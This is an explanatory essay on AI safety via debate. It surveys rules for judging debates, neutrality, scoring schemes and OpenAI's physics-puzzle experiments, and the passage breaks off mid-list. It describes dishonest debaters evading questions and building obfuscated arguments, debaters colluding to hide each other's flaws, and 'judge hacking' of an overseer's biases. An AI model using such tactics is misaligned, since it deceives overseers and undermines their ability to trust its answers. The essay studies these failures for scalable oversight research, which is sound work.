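# Neutral rules for deciding who loses an AI debate

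## How an AI debate is judged, and what a neutral rule would be

AI debate is a method of training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about a question and a judge, who knows less than they do, decides which of them has lost. The verdict sets the reward both systems learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise work that people cannot check. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well even if they cannot perform them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Harder tasks have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach something the judge can decide.

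A judge who could see which answer was right would not need the debate, so the judge must base the verdict on something else they can see, such as a contradiction between two of a debater's statements or a claim that a debater never backed up. A rule of defeat is a stated condition under which the judge must declare that a debater has lost. The rule is neutral if the judge can apply it without first deciding whether the disputed claim is true.

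### The game and its reward

In an AI debate, both debaters see a question, such as whether to interview a job applicant, along with the applicant's résumé. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. Afterwards, the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one debater's win is the other's loss.

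*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs formally. Let V be the verifier (the judge, modelled as a procedure that follows fixed rules), x the question, and **a** and **b** what the two debaters contribute. The first debater's expected payoff is P[V(x, **a**, **b**) = 1], the probability that the verifier rules in its favour, and the second debater's is 1 − P[V(x, **a**, **b**) = 1]. Neither expression includes a term for truth, so truth can affect the payoffs only through V, the judge's decision rule.

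Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but decided against it. Because no one has a definition of honesty in advance, the debaters could collude on false statements that sound consistent. A zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other.

The debaters train by self-play, as the Go program AlphaZero did. The same network can play both debaters, and it learns from the verdicts on its own debates. To save human time, a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of them. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. The three authors hope that training approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own, and that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope rests on what they call their central claim, that "it is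 harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter to be tested in each setting. OpenAI added in its 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, that self-play had worked well for Go but had no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play.

The debaters in this game choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a worse one, then see who wins. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" come from this arrangement.

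### An instruction the judge cannot simply apply

A human judge needs to be told what to reward. The sample instruction in the 2018 paper is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This describes the desired result well enough, but it doesn't tell the judge how to determine what is true. If the debaters make two incompatible statements, either of which would be useful if true, the judge must already know which one is true to apply the instruction, and that is the question the debate was meant to help the judge answer.

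A person in that position probably falls back on prior opinion. Irving and colleagues discuss this as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by whether the conclusion follows. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge happens to believe, the opponent may have no argument that will change the judge's mind.

Go, their own comparison, has a rule for counting the final score, so a novice who cannot tell a strong move from a weak one can still reliably decide who won. "Most useful true thing" has no such counting rule.

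Under the proposal, the debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and that the losing side sees no way to overturn, and that side then resigns. The judge is not supposed to rule on the opening answers, but can use the instruction on this later statement. Something still has to make the debaters reach that statement, and keep them from leaving that line of argument when it turns against them.

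### The holiday example and the first rule of defeat

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so Bob seems to be ahead. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each statement changes which answer looks better, so the debate should not end when the judge first feels sure.

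The debaters never discuss most of the subject, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and replies as a tree, far too large to show anyone. A single debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each has picked its best available argument or reply at every branch, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

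If Alice instead responds to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win at once under the 2018 proposal. Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, and "agents which switch arguments admit defeat and lose". This early rule of defeat is neutral because the judge can apply it without knowing anything about passports, climates or Hawaii. The judge only needs to know that Alice has dropped the answer she was defending.

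The rule can also produce a verdict that looks wrong. Bob wins even though Hawaii may well be the best of the three destinations, since it is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there. Irving and colleagues grant that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend it on the grounds that, by the end of training, a debater would already be using the best arguments available and so would have opened with Hawaii. The loss is meant to train Alice to do that in later debates.

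An experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave some evidence that holding a debater to one claim matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. Given six random pixels and no debate, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest program won 74.4% of games when the dishonest one could change its false digit during play, and 88.9% when it had to commit to one beforehand. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. Commitment helps the honest program because it then has only one false digit to beat instead of nine. But the experiment was small, and the software enforced the commitment, so no judge had to notice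 that a debater had changed its story, which can be hard to establish in ordinary language.

### How large an argument a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a way to measure how much a single path through the tree can represent. In this analysis, the judge is a program instead of a human, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Three classes of yes-or-no problem then mark the limits of what such a judge can decide.

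NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check in full. One system can give the judge that proof, so no opponent is needed.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The complete argument for an answer to such a problem may be exponentially large, but a debate of polynomial length can settle the problem if both sides play optimally. Alice should win when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1. This means that she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge H accepts.

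NEXP contains problems for which even a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof, too long for the judge to read or for a debater to write out. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research of late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues put debate at this level once a debater can cross-examine its opponent by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate with each other.

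Irving and colleagues use counting primes to illustrate PSPACE. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. Replacing a disputed claim with one of the smaller claims that support it is called recursion. For numbers of n bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates but only about n rounds. The judge adds, subtracts and tests one number, without ever working out the disputed total.

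These results are limited evidence about human judges. The 2018 paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer. Somebody still has to find that judge, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a person given the sample instruction is one. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that debate reaches a smaller class if one drops optimal play and counts only what a polynomial-time human can verify. Irving and colleagues themselves call the classes analogies.

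### What an instruction to the judge has to achieve

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2020), set out three requirements that an instruction to judges must meet for debate to work. First, it must make truthful play the equilibrium for the questions at hand. Second, it must give a useful training signal (the reward from verdicts that shapes how debaters argue later) while the debaters are still far from equilibrium, or training may never get there. Third, people must actually follow it, given some coaching. He considered this third requirement separately for early and late training, because a judge faces poor debaters early and good ones late, and may be tempted to depart from the instruction for different reasons in each period. Demski tested several verdict rules against these requirements and found none that met them all.

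Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater shown to have lied should lose. That assumption is often false, but they argued that this does not matter for optimal play, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy, it makes no difference what the judge does when both debaters lie. This seems right as an argument about equilibrium. But they also worried about training, where both debaters may lie for a long time and a judge who reliably favours only complete honesty gives neither of them a reason to lie a little less.

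The rule against switching has a similar weakness. Early in training, switching from Alaska to Hawaii may be Alice's best move in the debate, but it makes her lose. She may learn either to open with Hawaii or to defend Alaska to the end. Late in training, the problem is that the judge has to award the debate to Bali while privately preferring Hawaii, and some judges will not do this.

Even if both debaters became honest, they might not stay that way. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. They also say that behaviour near equilibrium depends critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having a flaw pointed out.

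### Neutral between what?

People who ask for a neutral rule may mean any of three things, and a rule can have one of them without the others.

**Neutrality between seats** means that a debater's chances do not depend on whether it speaks first or second. In the six-pixel MNIST game, when the liar could change its claim, the honest program won 67.4% of games moving first and 81.5% moving second. Forcing the liar to commit to a claim raised these rates to 87.4% and 90.4%, narrowing the gap from about 14 percentage points to 3. To even out the seats, Irving and colleagues suggest letting both debaters speak at once, playing every debate twice with the seats exchanged, or giving one side a handicap, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go.

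Demski raised a problem with the order of answering that a handicap would not fix. If the first debater can pick the best answer and the second must pick a different one, the second usually defends a worse one. A judge who knows this will treat the order as evidence. If both answer at once, two copies of one network may well give the same answer, and they learn nothing from the verdict. He thought it might help not to tell the judge who answered first, though the debaters could still argue about which answer looked like the second choice.

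**Neutrality between claims** means that the rule does not make one answer easier to defend than another for reasons unrelated to truth. A judge's biases can undermine this neutrality. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier: if judges drop a bias once someone reveals it, debates may end up unbiased, but if they welcome statements that flatter the bias, they will train debaters to make such statements.

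A rule can favour one kind of claim even when the judge is unbiased. In the MNIST game, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let the programs reveal only pixels containing ink. The natural way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point at an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which the rule did not allow. Both programs were under the same restriction, so swapping their seats would not have removed the bias.

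**Neutrality between standards** concerns what counts as a good argument. In the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. The one-flaw standard keeps debates short, but it disadvantages a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, none of which was meant to prove the conclusion alone. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

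Barnes and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in debates about physics puzzles. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. If that framework became the basis of the debate, the honest debater was left attacking its details, and did worse than when it built a case itself. They responded by having both debaters present a constructive argument and attack the other's, with simultaneous moves, which gives the two sides equal opportunities. The judge still has to choose between two ways of setting up the problem, and Demski observed that arguments which divide up the world differently can be very hard to compare.

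## Verdicts by opinion, by the last word, by the first falsehood and by points

### Voting for the side the judge believes

Under the simplest rule, the judge hears both debaters and then votes for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Demski would have liked this to be enough, because the judge would only ever have to report an honest opinion. The rule isn't neutral, because the judge decides the disputed claim as well as they can and the debate only supplies information. It rewards whatever changes the judge's opinion, and exposing a lie may not change it.

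Suppose the judge gives odds of 9 to 1 that the first speaker is right, and the second speaker then proves that the first has said something false. Suppose also that debaters say something false in a fifth of debates when defending a right answer and in half when defending a wrong one. The false statement multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. That leaves odds of 3.6 to 1, or about 78%, that the first speaker is right, so an honest judge still votes for it.

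Early in training, when both debaters constantly say false things, a lie is even weaker evidence about who is right. A debater also gains nothing from improving its arguments if they are still too weak to change the vote. Demski compared this with school debating, where the topics are familiar and judges who voted by their own opinion would rarely reward good arguing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on an AI judge's verdicts, provides some evidence of slow learning. A critic's reward rose only slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The experiments used mathematics, and the paper warns that judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

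Demski thinks that past some point, the training signal gets worse as the debaters get more truthful. Late in training, a judge who expects the first speaker to have the better answer will assume that the second speaker's objections are probably lies. Even a proven falsehood by the first speaker may look like a slip that doesn't affect their answer. The judge stops checking, and the first speaker then has no reason to stay honest.

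A judge's distrust doesn't solve this. If the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list and the judge can add only two numbers at a time, the judge can check only a few of the many totals in the debate, which isn't enough to work out the full sum. Demski allowed that a judge with moderate trust might do better, but wanted to see an argument for it.

### A judge who updates only on what the debaters reveal

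In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a simple mathematical model of a judge who votes by opinion. They call it a feature debate. A list of features, w = (w₁, w₂, …), describes the world completely, and each feature is a number from 0 to 1. The question is what value some function f(w) takes, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world and state answers a₁ and a₂. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features because the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check that feature and punish the lie.

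The judge's final belief is f̂ = E_π[f | revealed features]. This is the average of f over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed, weighted by π, the judge's prior belief about how likely each world is. The first debater receives

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives −u₁, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief comes out ahead. The judge treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring the fact that the debaters chose them.

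A long enough debate produces the correct answer. If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so f̂ equals f(w). But Kovařík and Carey show that if f depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach 1, the largest possible.

Suppose a claim is true only if four conditions all hold. They do hold, but the judge initially gives each an even chance, and each debater has two turns. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals that two of the conditions hold. The dishonest debater answers 0 and uses its turns on irrelevant features. The judge's belief rises from 1/16 to 1/4, so the honest debater's reward is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. It loses with the right answer, even though nobody has said anything false. An answer of 1/4 would earn the highest reward, so both debaters would learn to give it. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs more arguments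 than the other to make its case.

A single failed condition would have refuted the claim, and the dishonest debater had two chances to reveal one but never did. This is strong evidence that all four conditions hold. A person judging this debate might notice that evidence, but the judge in the model ignores it.

The model also assumes that the judge's prior is accurate. Kovařík and Carey warn that if the judge is biased, failures they prove only for the worst cases might become the norm. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the danger that advanced AI systems will learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases.

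Voting by opinion does better when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the answer. Each piece then has a fixed weight, log(P(evidence | yes) / P(evidence | no)), which the judge adds to their starting log-odds. The debaters each play their heaviest pieces, and it makes no difference who goes first. The judge's remaining error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the total weights of the two sides' unplayed evidence. If debaters play their heaviest pieces first, the judge can stop early once the trailing debater can't catch up, because a debater with m turns left whose last piece had weight s can add at most m × s.

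### Letting an unrefuted statement stand

A judge can also count a statement as true if the opponent leaves it unanswered and as false if the opponent refutes it, unless the first debater then refutes the refutation, and so on. Demski attributed this rule to judges of high-school debate. In the example of the four conditions, the honest debater would win by asserting that all four hold, because the opponent would have no counterexample. The judge needs no opinion on the disputed claim but still has to decide whether a reply is a refutation.

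Demski called deciding by the last word a terrible rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. If each reply counts as refuting the one before it, the opening claim stands after an even number of replies and falls after an odd number. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the last reply was any good, and its author knows that no one will answer it.

The last word can be a large advantage even when the judge votes by opinion, as in Kovařík and Carey's model. In one example, the answer is 1 if an odd number of features have the value 1, and 0 if an even number do. The judge starts out expecting almost every feature to be 0. Each time a debater reveals a 1, the judge's belief about the answer switches between near 0 and near 1, and this continues for as long as the debate lasts. If both debaters play optimally, the one who argues second gains |a₁ − a₂|, the whole distance between their answers.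 Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order of argument as a practical test. If the rewards change by much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

A debater can also use up the other side's time. In another of their examples, a claim has one unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Together, the two don't change the judge's expectation until a debater mentions one of them. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the claim drops to 0, and the honest debater needs a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has k parts, the honest debater needs k turns to answer a single objection. Under the last-word rule, the objection stands if the debate ends before the honest debater has revealed every part.

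Kovařík and Carey suggest choosing the speaking order at random. Demski suggested hiding the length of the debate, because if debaters know which statement is last, that statement can be indefensible. The statement before it only has to survive one reply, and the one before that two. He proposed ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn, so that each statement faces the same expected amount of scrutiny. Somebody still speaks last, but that debater can't plan on it. Paul Christiano, replying to Demski, would trust an unchallenged statement only as far as the rest of the debate could have tested it.

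### Ending the debate at the first falsehood

Demski got the idea for a wider rule from the 2018 rule that a debater who switches arguments loses. Under the wider rule, the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes by opinion. Unlike voting by opinion alone, this rule makes every exposed lie decisive. Demski at first expected it to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

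He gave up this idea after writing an imaginary debate about the sum of a list of numbers, in which the judge can't add more than two. The first debater says the total is 92. The second asks for support, and the first replies, "I have no incentive to." The second gives its own total, 91, and breaks it down into 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. The first debater calls this a lie but won't point out where the mistake is.

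The first debater openly explains that the judge already trusts it more, so it wins by default as long as it says nothing that anyone could refute. The second debater protests that each side is supposed to support its claims with smaller ones that the other can attack, since otherwise the judge has no way to decide. The first answers that the rules don't say so. There isn't enough time to add up the whole list, so no evidence could prove a total. The verdict comes down to trust, and the first debater wins.

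Demski doesn't say which total is right, but the result is the same either way. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91 but can't check either of those figures, so neither debater has said anything the judge can recognise as false. The judge then decides by their own opinion, which favours whoever spoke first.

The second debater also took more risk, since it made three claims and the first made only one. The rule counts any statement the judge thinks is wrong, so even a true but surprising statement can lose the debate. If each of an honest debater's statements has a 5% chance of looking false, a debater who makes ten has about a 40% chance of losing. Training on these verdicts would teach debaters to say as little as possible, when the purpose of the debate was to give the judge more information.

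### Kosoy's case for the honest opinion

Under the first-falsehood rule, the judge falls back on their own opinion when neither debater says anything false, so it matters whether voting by opinion can work. Vanessa Kosoy, answering Demski, argued that the judge should say what they honestly think and that the designers should fix the problems elsewhere. To make up for the weak signal in early training, they could first train the system on human debates. They could also let it observe people for a long time and learn to predict their behavior, which includes how they rule as judges.

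Kosoy would deal with the bias towards the first speaker by asking yes-or-no questions and assigning the sides, so that one debater always argues for "yes" and the other for "no". The judge then can't infer who is right from who speaks first. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his worries. However, one debater now has to defend the wrong answer, so there can't be an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. The only question left is whether the judge usually sees through false claims, given enough time. Demski also passed on a criticism from Misha Yagudin that yes-or-no questions are seldom as simple as they look. The best answer may be "it depends", and the debate may turn into an argument about what the question means.

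Assigning sides can also force a debater to argue against what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), this made debaters less persuasive on subjective questions. Fixing the sides may therefore favour the answer the model already holds, which helps only when that answer is right.

For questions with free answers, Kosoy proposed replacing the vote with probabilities. The judge gives a probability p₁ that the first answer is correct and p₂ that the second is. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second receives p₂ − p₁. This partly solves the problem of exposed lies. In the earlier example, the lie lowered the first speaker's chance of being right from 90% to 78% without changing the vote. If exactly one answer is correct, the reward p₁ − p₂ falls from 0.80 to about 0.57, so the debater loses some reward for lying even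 though the judge still believes its answer.

Demski's worry about identical answers remained, since both debaters would then receive 0. He had assumed that the first speaker would win ties, which gives the second a reason to tell a plausible lie when the first has already given the best answer. Kosoy replied that a learning system that receives 0 on a scale from −1 to +1 has no reason to stop looking for something better, but conceded that two debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers. Kosoy also saw that treating the debaters equally doesn't prevent the judge from becoming complacent. As the answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments.

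Kosoy's last proposal uses four agents. A1 and A2 each write an answer and then drop out, and B1 and B2 debate the two answers. Before A1 and A2 answer, a coin toss makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. Only those two see the result. The proponent receives the probability the judge gives its answer, and the opponent receives minus that number. B1 and B2 receive p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁, as before. If A1 is the proponent and the judge settles on p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.2, A1 gets 0.7, A2 gets −0.7, B1 gets 0.5 and B2 gets −0.5.

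The judge can't favour the proponent without knowing which agent that was, and B1 and B2 can't prove which it was as long as they have no access to the inner workings of A1 and A2. But the opponent's reward doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of the opponent's own answer, so the opponent does best with whatever answer makes the proponent's look worst. That will probably be the truth when the proponent is wrong, and a decoy when the proponent is right.

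### A score for every turn

Demski later proposed a different kind of rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, in which the judge scores each turn and the scores add up. One debater opens with a proposal. The two then take turns, and the debate stops with some probability after each turn, or when neither has more to say. After each contribution, the judge asks whether it would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the debater who made it gets +1 and the other gets −2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

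In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second replies that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second debater gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first then points out that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge changes sides, so the first debater gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second then concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second had conceded at the start, both would have finished on 0.

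The scheme assumes that people can be shown why something is bad. Stuart Armstrong had conjectured that whenever a state of the world violates people's values, someone could explain to them why it is bad. Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal in this way a defeater. He further assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including any bad argument offered as a defeater. This assumption has some appeal because it is hard to say what an indescribably bad argument would be. But as one reader commented, the judge must also see that a description of the flaw fits the argument in front of them.

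The size of the penalty matters because the debate may stop at any time. Suppose a debater has just lost a point fairly, and consider what it gains from a false but convincing reply. It gets 1 point at once. With probability p the debate ends there. Otherwise the opponent refutes the reply and the debater loses L points. On average, the reply is worth

1 − L(1 − p),

while conceding is worth 0. If L = 1, the reply is worth p, so lying always pays as long as there is any chance of getting the last word. If L = 2, it is worth 2p − 1, and lying pays only when p is more than 1/2. This is why Demski takes away 2 points for a defeat and gives only 1 for a success.

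The calculation assumes that the opponent always refutes the lie. If the opponent succeeds only with probability q, the value of a false reply becomes 1 − Lq(1 − p).

| Chance the debate ends (p) | Chance of refutation if it continues (q) | Value of lying, L = 1 | Value of lying, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.37 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.55 | +0.10 |

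With a penalty of 2 and a debate that seldom stops early, lying is worthwhile once the opponent fails to refute it about half the time. A larger penalty would deter more lies, but it would also deter honest objections. Let r be the probability that the opponent answers a true objection with a false one that convinces the judge. If we ignore any further replies, a true objection is worth 1 − Lr(1 − p). A penalty can deter lies without deterring honest objections only if q is greater than r, which means opponents must be more likely to refute a lie than a truth.

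Demski reached a similar conclusion with a rougher argument. He wrote that lying should be more than twice as hard as telling the truth for training to move towards honesty. This is a demanding condition because lies differ, so even the easiest lie has to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

### False defeaters and the case for zero-sum reward

Perhaps every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the judge for a while. Demski called such a reply a pseudo-defeater if it is dishonest. He argued that honesty would still be an equilibrium, because an honest opponent concedes to a true statement and attacks a false one. But against an opponent who may be dishonest, a true statement may be no safer than a false one. Either debater can then gain 1 point at any time by making the other lose 2. Demski compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game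 in which each player gains by harming the other, but both do better if neither does).

The sensible response is to resign early, before the losses mount up. But honest debaters also resign early, because they have nothing to object to. A researcher who sees two debaters fall silent can't tell whether training has worked. Short debates also give the debaters little practice in exposing lies.

Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued that debate needs a zero-sum reward, and Demski quotes his argument in full. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater will speak up. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, it will keep the flaw to itself, an incentive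 that Kovařík and Carey describe as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Kovařík expects any departure from zero-sum rewards to create some conflict of this kind between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' combined reward.

Demski's scoring gives debaters a reason to collude. Each successful refutation adds 1 point and removes 2, so it lowers the pair's combined score by 1. Their highest possible total is 0, which they reach by never refuting each other. When a reader raised this problem, Demski answered that the objection treats the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each move only for its immediate result, a system in a prisoner's dilemma learns to defect, and here defecting means exposing the other debater. Because his scheme is meant to make both debaters honest, researchers could also penalise any sign of deliberate lying that they found inside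 the network. In a zero-sum debate, where one side often has to lie, the same penalty might stop training altogether.

A recent experiment gives some support to the view that opposed goals have drawbacks. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to work together to find the point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. The difference is large, but it comes from instructing the models to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn if training gave them a reason to cover for each other, which is Kovařík's worry.

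Rohin Shah, commenting on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, doubted that Demski's scheme needed to give up zero-sum reward. If every dishonest argument has a defeater, and the honest debater soon reaches an argument that has none, the honest debater gets the last word and wins under an ordinary verdict at the end. The extra penalty could even make things worse, because the first debater might open with a lie and the second might concede for fear of a false reply to its honest objection. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Preventing it would require keeping the opponent's chance of finding such a false reply below 50% in every case, which he called a high bar.

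Shah also considered the worst case, in which every argument has a convincing defeater. The debaters then can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones by how the game goes, because both kinds will meet a successful reply. Under any scoring rule based on the judge's reactions, some dishonest strategy does as well as the honest one, so no such rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scores to zero-sum reward. The advantage he had claimed for them depended on "pretty weird assumptions", under which debate seemed bound to fail anyway. He kept a weaker hope that convincing lies, though they exist, are harder to find during training than honest refutations. But if lies are that hard to find, a losing debater can't keep inventing them, which is what the penalty of 2 was meant to prevent.

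## Ruling only on the last small claim

In Demski's imaginary debate about a list of numbers, the first debater won by stating a total and refusing to support it. Recursion, which the prime-counting example introduced, removes that option by requiring a debater to support a disputed claim with smaller ones. The opponent then picks one of these to dispute next. The last claim is small enough for the judge to check, and whoever is right about it wins the whole debate. Paul Christiano explained in his exchange with Demski that if a debate about X turns up a disagreement about Y, the judge rules on Y alone and ignores the disagreement about X.

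Recursion is neutral towards the original question but not towards the last disputed claim, which the judge still decides using their own judgment.

The method is meant for cases where an AI system can reach an answer with a short computation that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version a human could judge may be far too long to read, so the debaters explore only one path through it.

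### Following one error down a list

Suppose a debate is about the sum of 7, 12, 18, 13, 9, 11, 15 and 6, which is 91, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The dishonest debater says the total is 92.

| Numbers in dispute | Dishonest debater's total | True total | How the dishonest debater defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 92 | 91 | The halves are 51 and 41 |
| 7, 12, 18, 13 | 51 | 50 | The pairs are 19 and 32 |
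| 18, 13 | 32 | 31 | The judge adds them |

The judge can check that 51 and 41 make 92. If the dishonest debater gave the true halves, 50 and 41, the judge would see that they make only 91. Any two halves that make 92 must therefore include a false one, which the honest debater can pursue. Making both halves false doesn't help the dishonest debater. For example, 53 and 39 also make 92, but the honest debater can attack either one.

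As with the primes, each round halves the problem, so a list of a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

The verdict shows that the dishonest debater made a false claim, but not that the total is 91. A debater who correctly answered 91 but split it into 51 and 40 would lose in the same way, so the honest debater needs a sound argument as well as the right answer.

### Knowing which half is wrong

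The judge has little to do because the honest debater has already tracked down the error. If the honest debater objects to the 41 instead of the 51, the dishonest debater can defend true figures from then on, and wins. A debater who had to guess would pick the right half and then the right pair only a quarter of the time. With 1,024 numbers, it would have to guess right nine times in a row, a chance of 1 in 512.

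Any debater who can add will find the error in the sum of a list, but in other subjects a debater may be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often deliberately build such an argument, known as an obfuscated argument. They also found that the honest debater can state its position accurately by giving probabilities that depend on each other. If it knows that the total of 92 is wrong but not which half's subtotal is wrong, it can give the 51 a 50% chance of being right and add that if the 51 is right, the 41 has no chance of being right. This records the disagreement but doesn't locate the error.

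### OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles

OpenAI tested debate on people in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues had human experts stand in for highly capable AI systems. One expert debated honestly and the other dishonestly, before a judge who lacked their expertise. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises.

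Good questions were hard to find. The team wanted puzzles that debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument would settle. A puzzle about slinkies failed because none of the debaters could convincingly explain what videos clearly showed. Several others turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for a second answer.

At first, the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare their accuracy with how well they did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, but even very smart, motivated people who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable judges.

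The team then set a stricter target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read the debate and decide. They reasoned that if honesty has a systematic advantage, judges should be right nearly every time. Checking whether a method clears a high threshold is also quicker than measuring a small improvement over a baseline. They didn't claim to have reached the target. Most of the tests were internal, and the researchers used them to find failures and revise the rules, so this work is better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how often they do.

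Free-form debates mostly went wrong because dishonest debaters evaded questions. They ignored them, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In theory, the debate should focus on the flaw the honest debater finds, but these tactics let dishonest debaters avoid it. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density varied throughout the iceberg. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and then asked a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and the debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

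### The rules that followed

The new rules made evasion harder by fixing what each debater had to do. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument made of two to four supporting claims. Each argument, including the claim or objection it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
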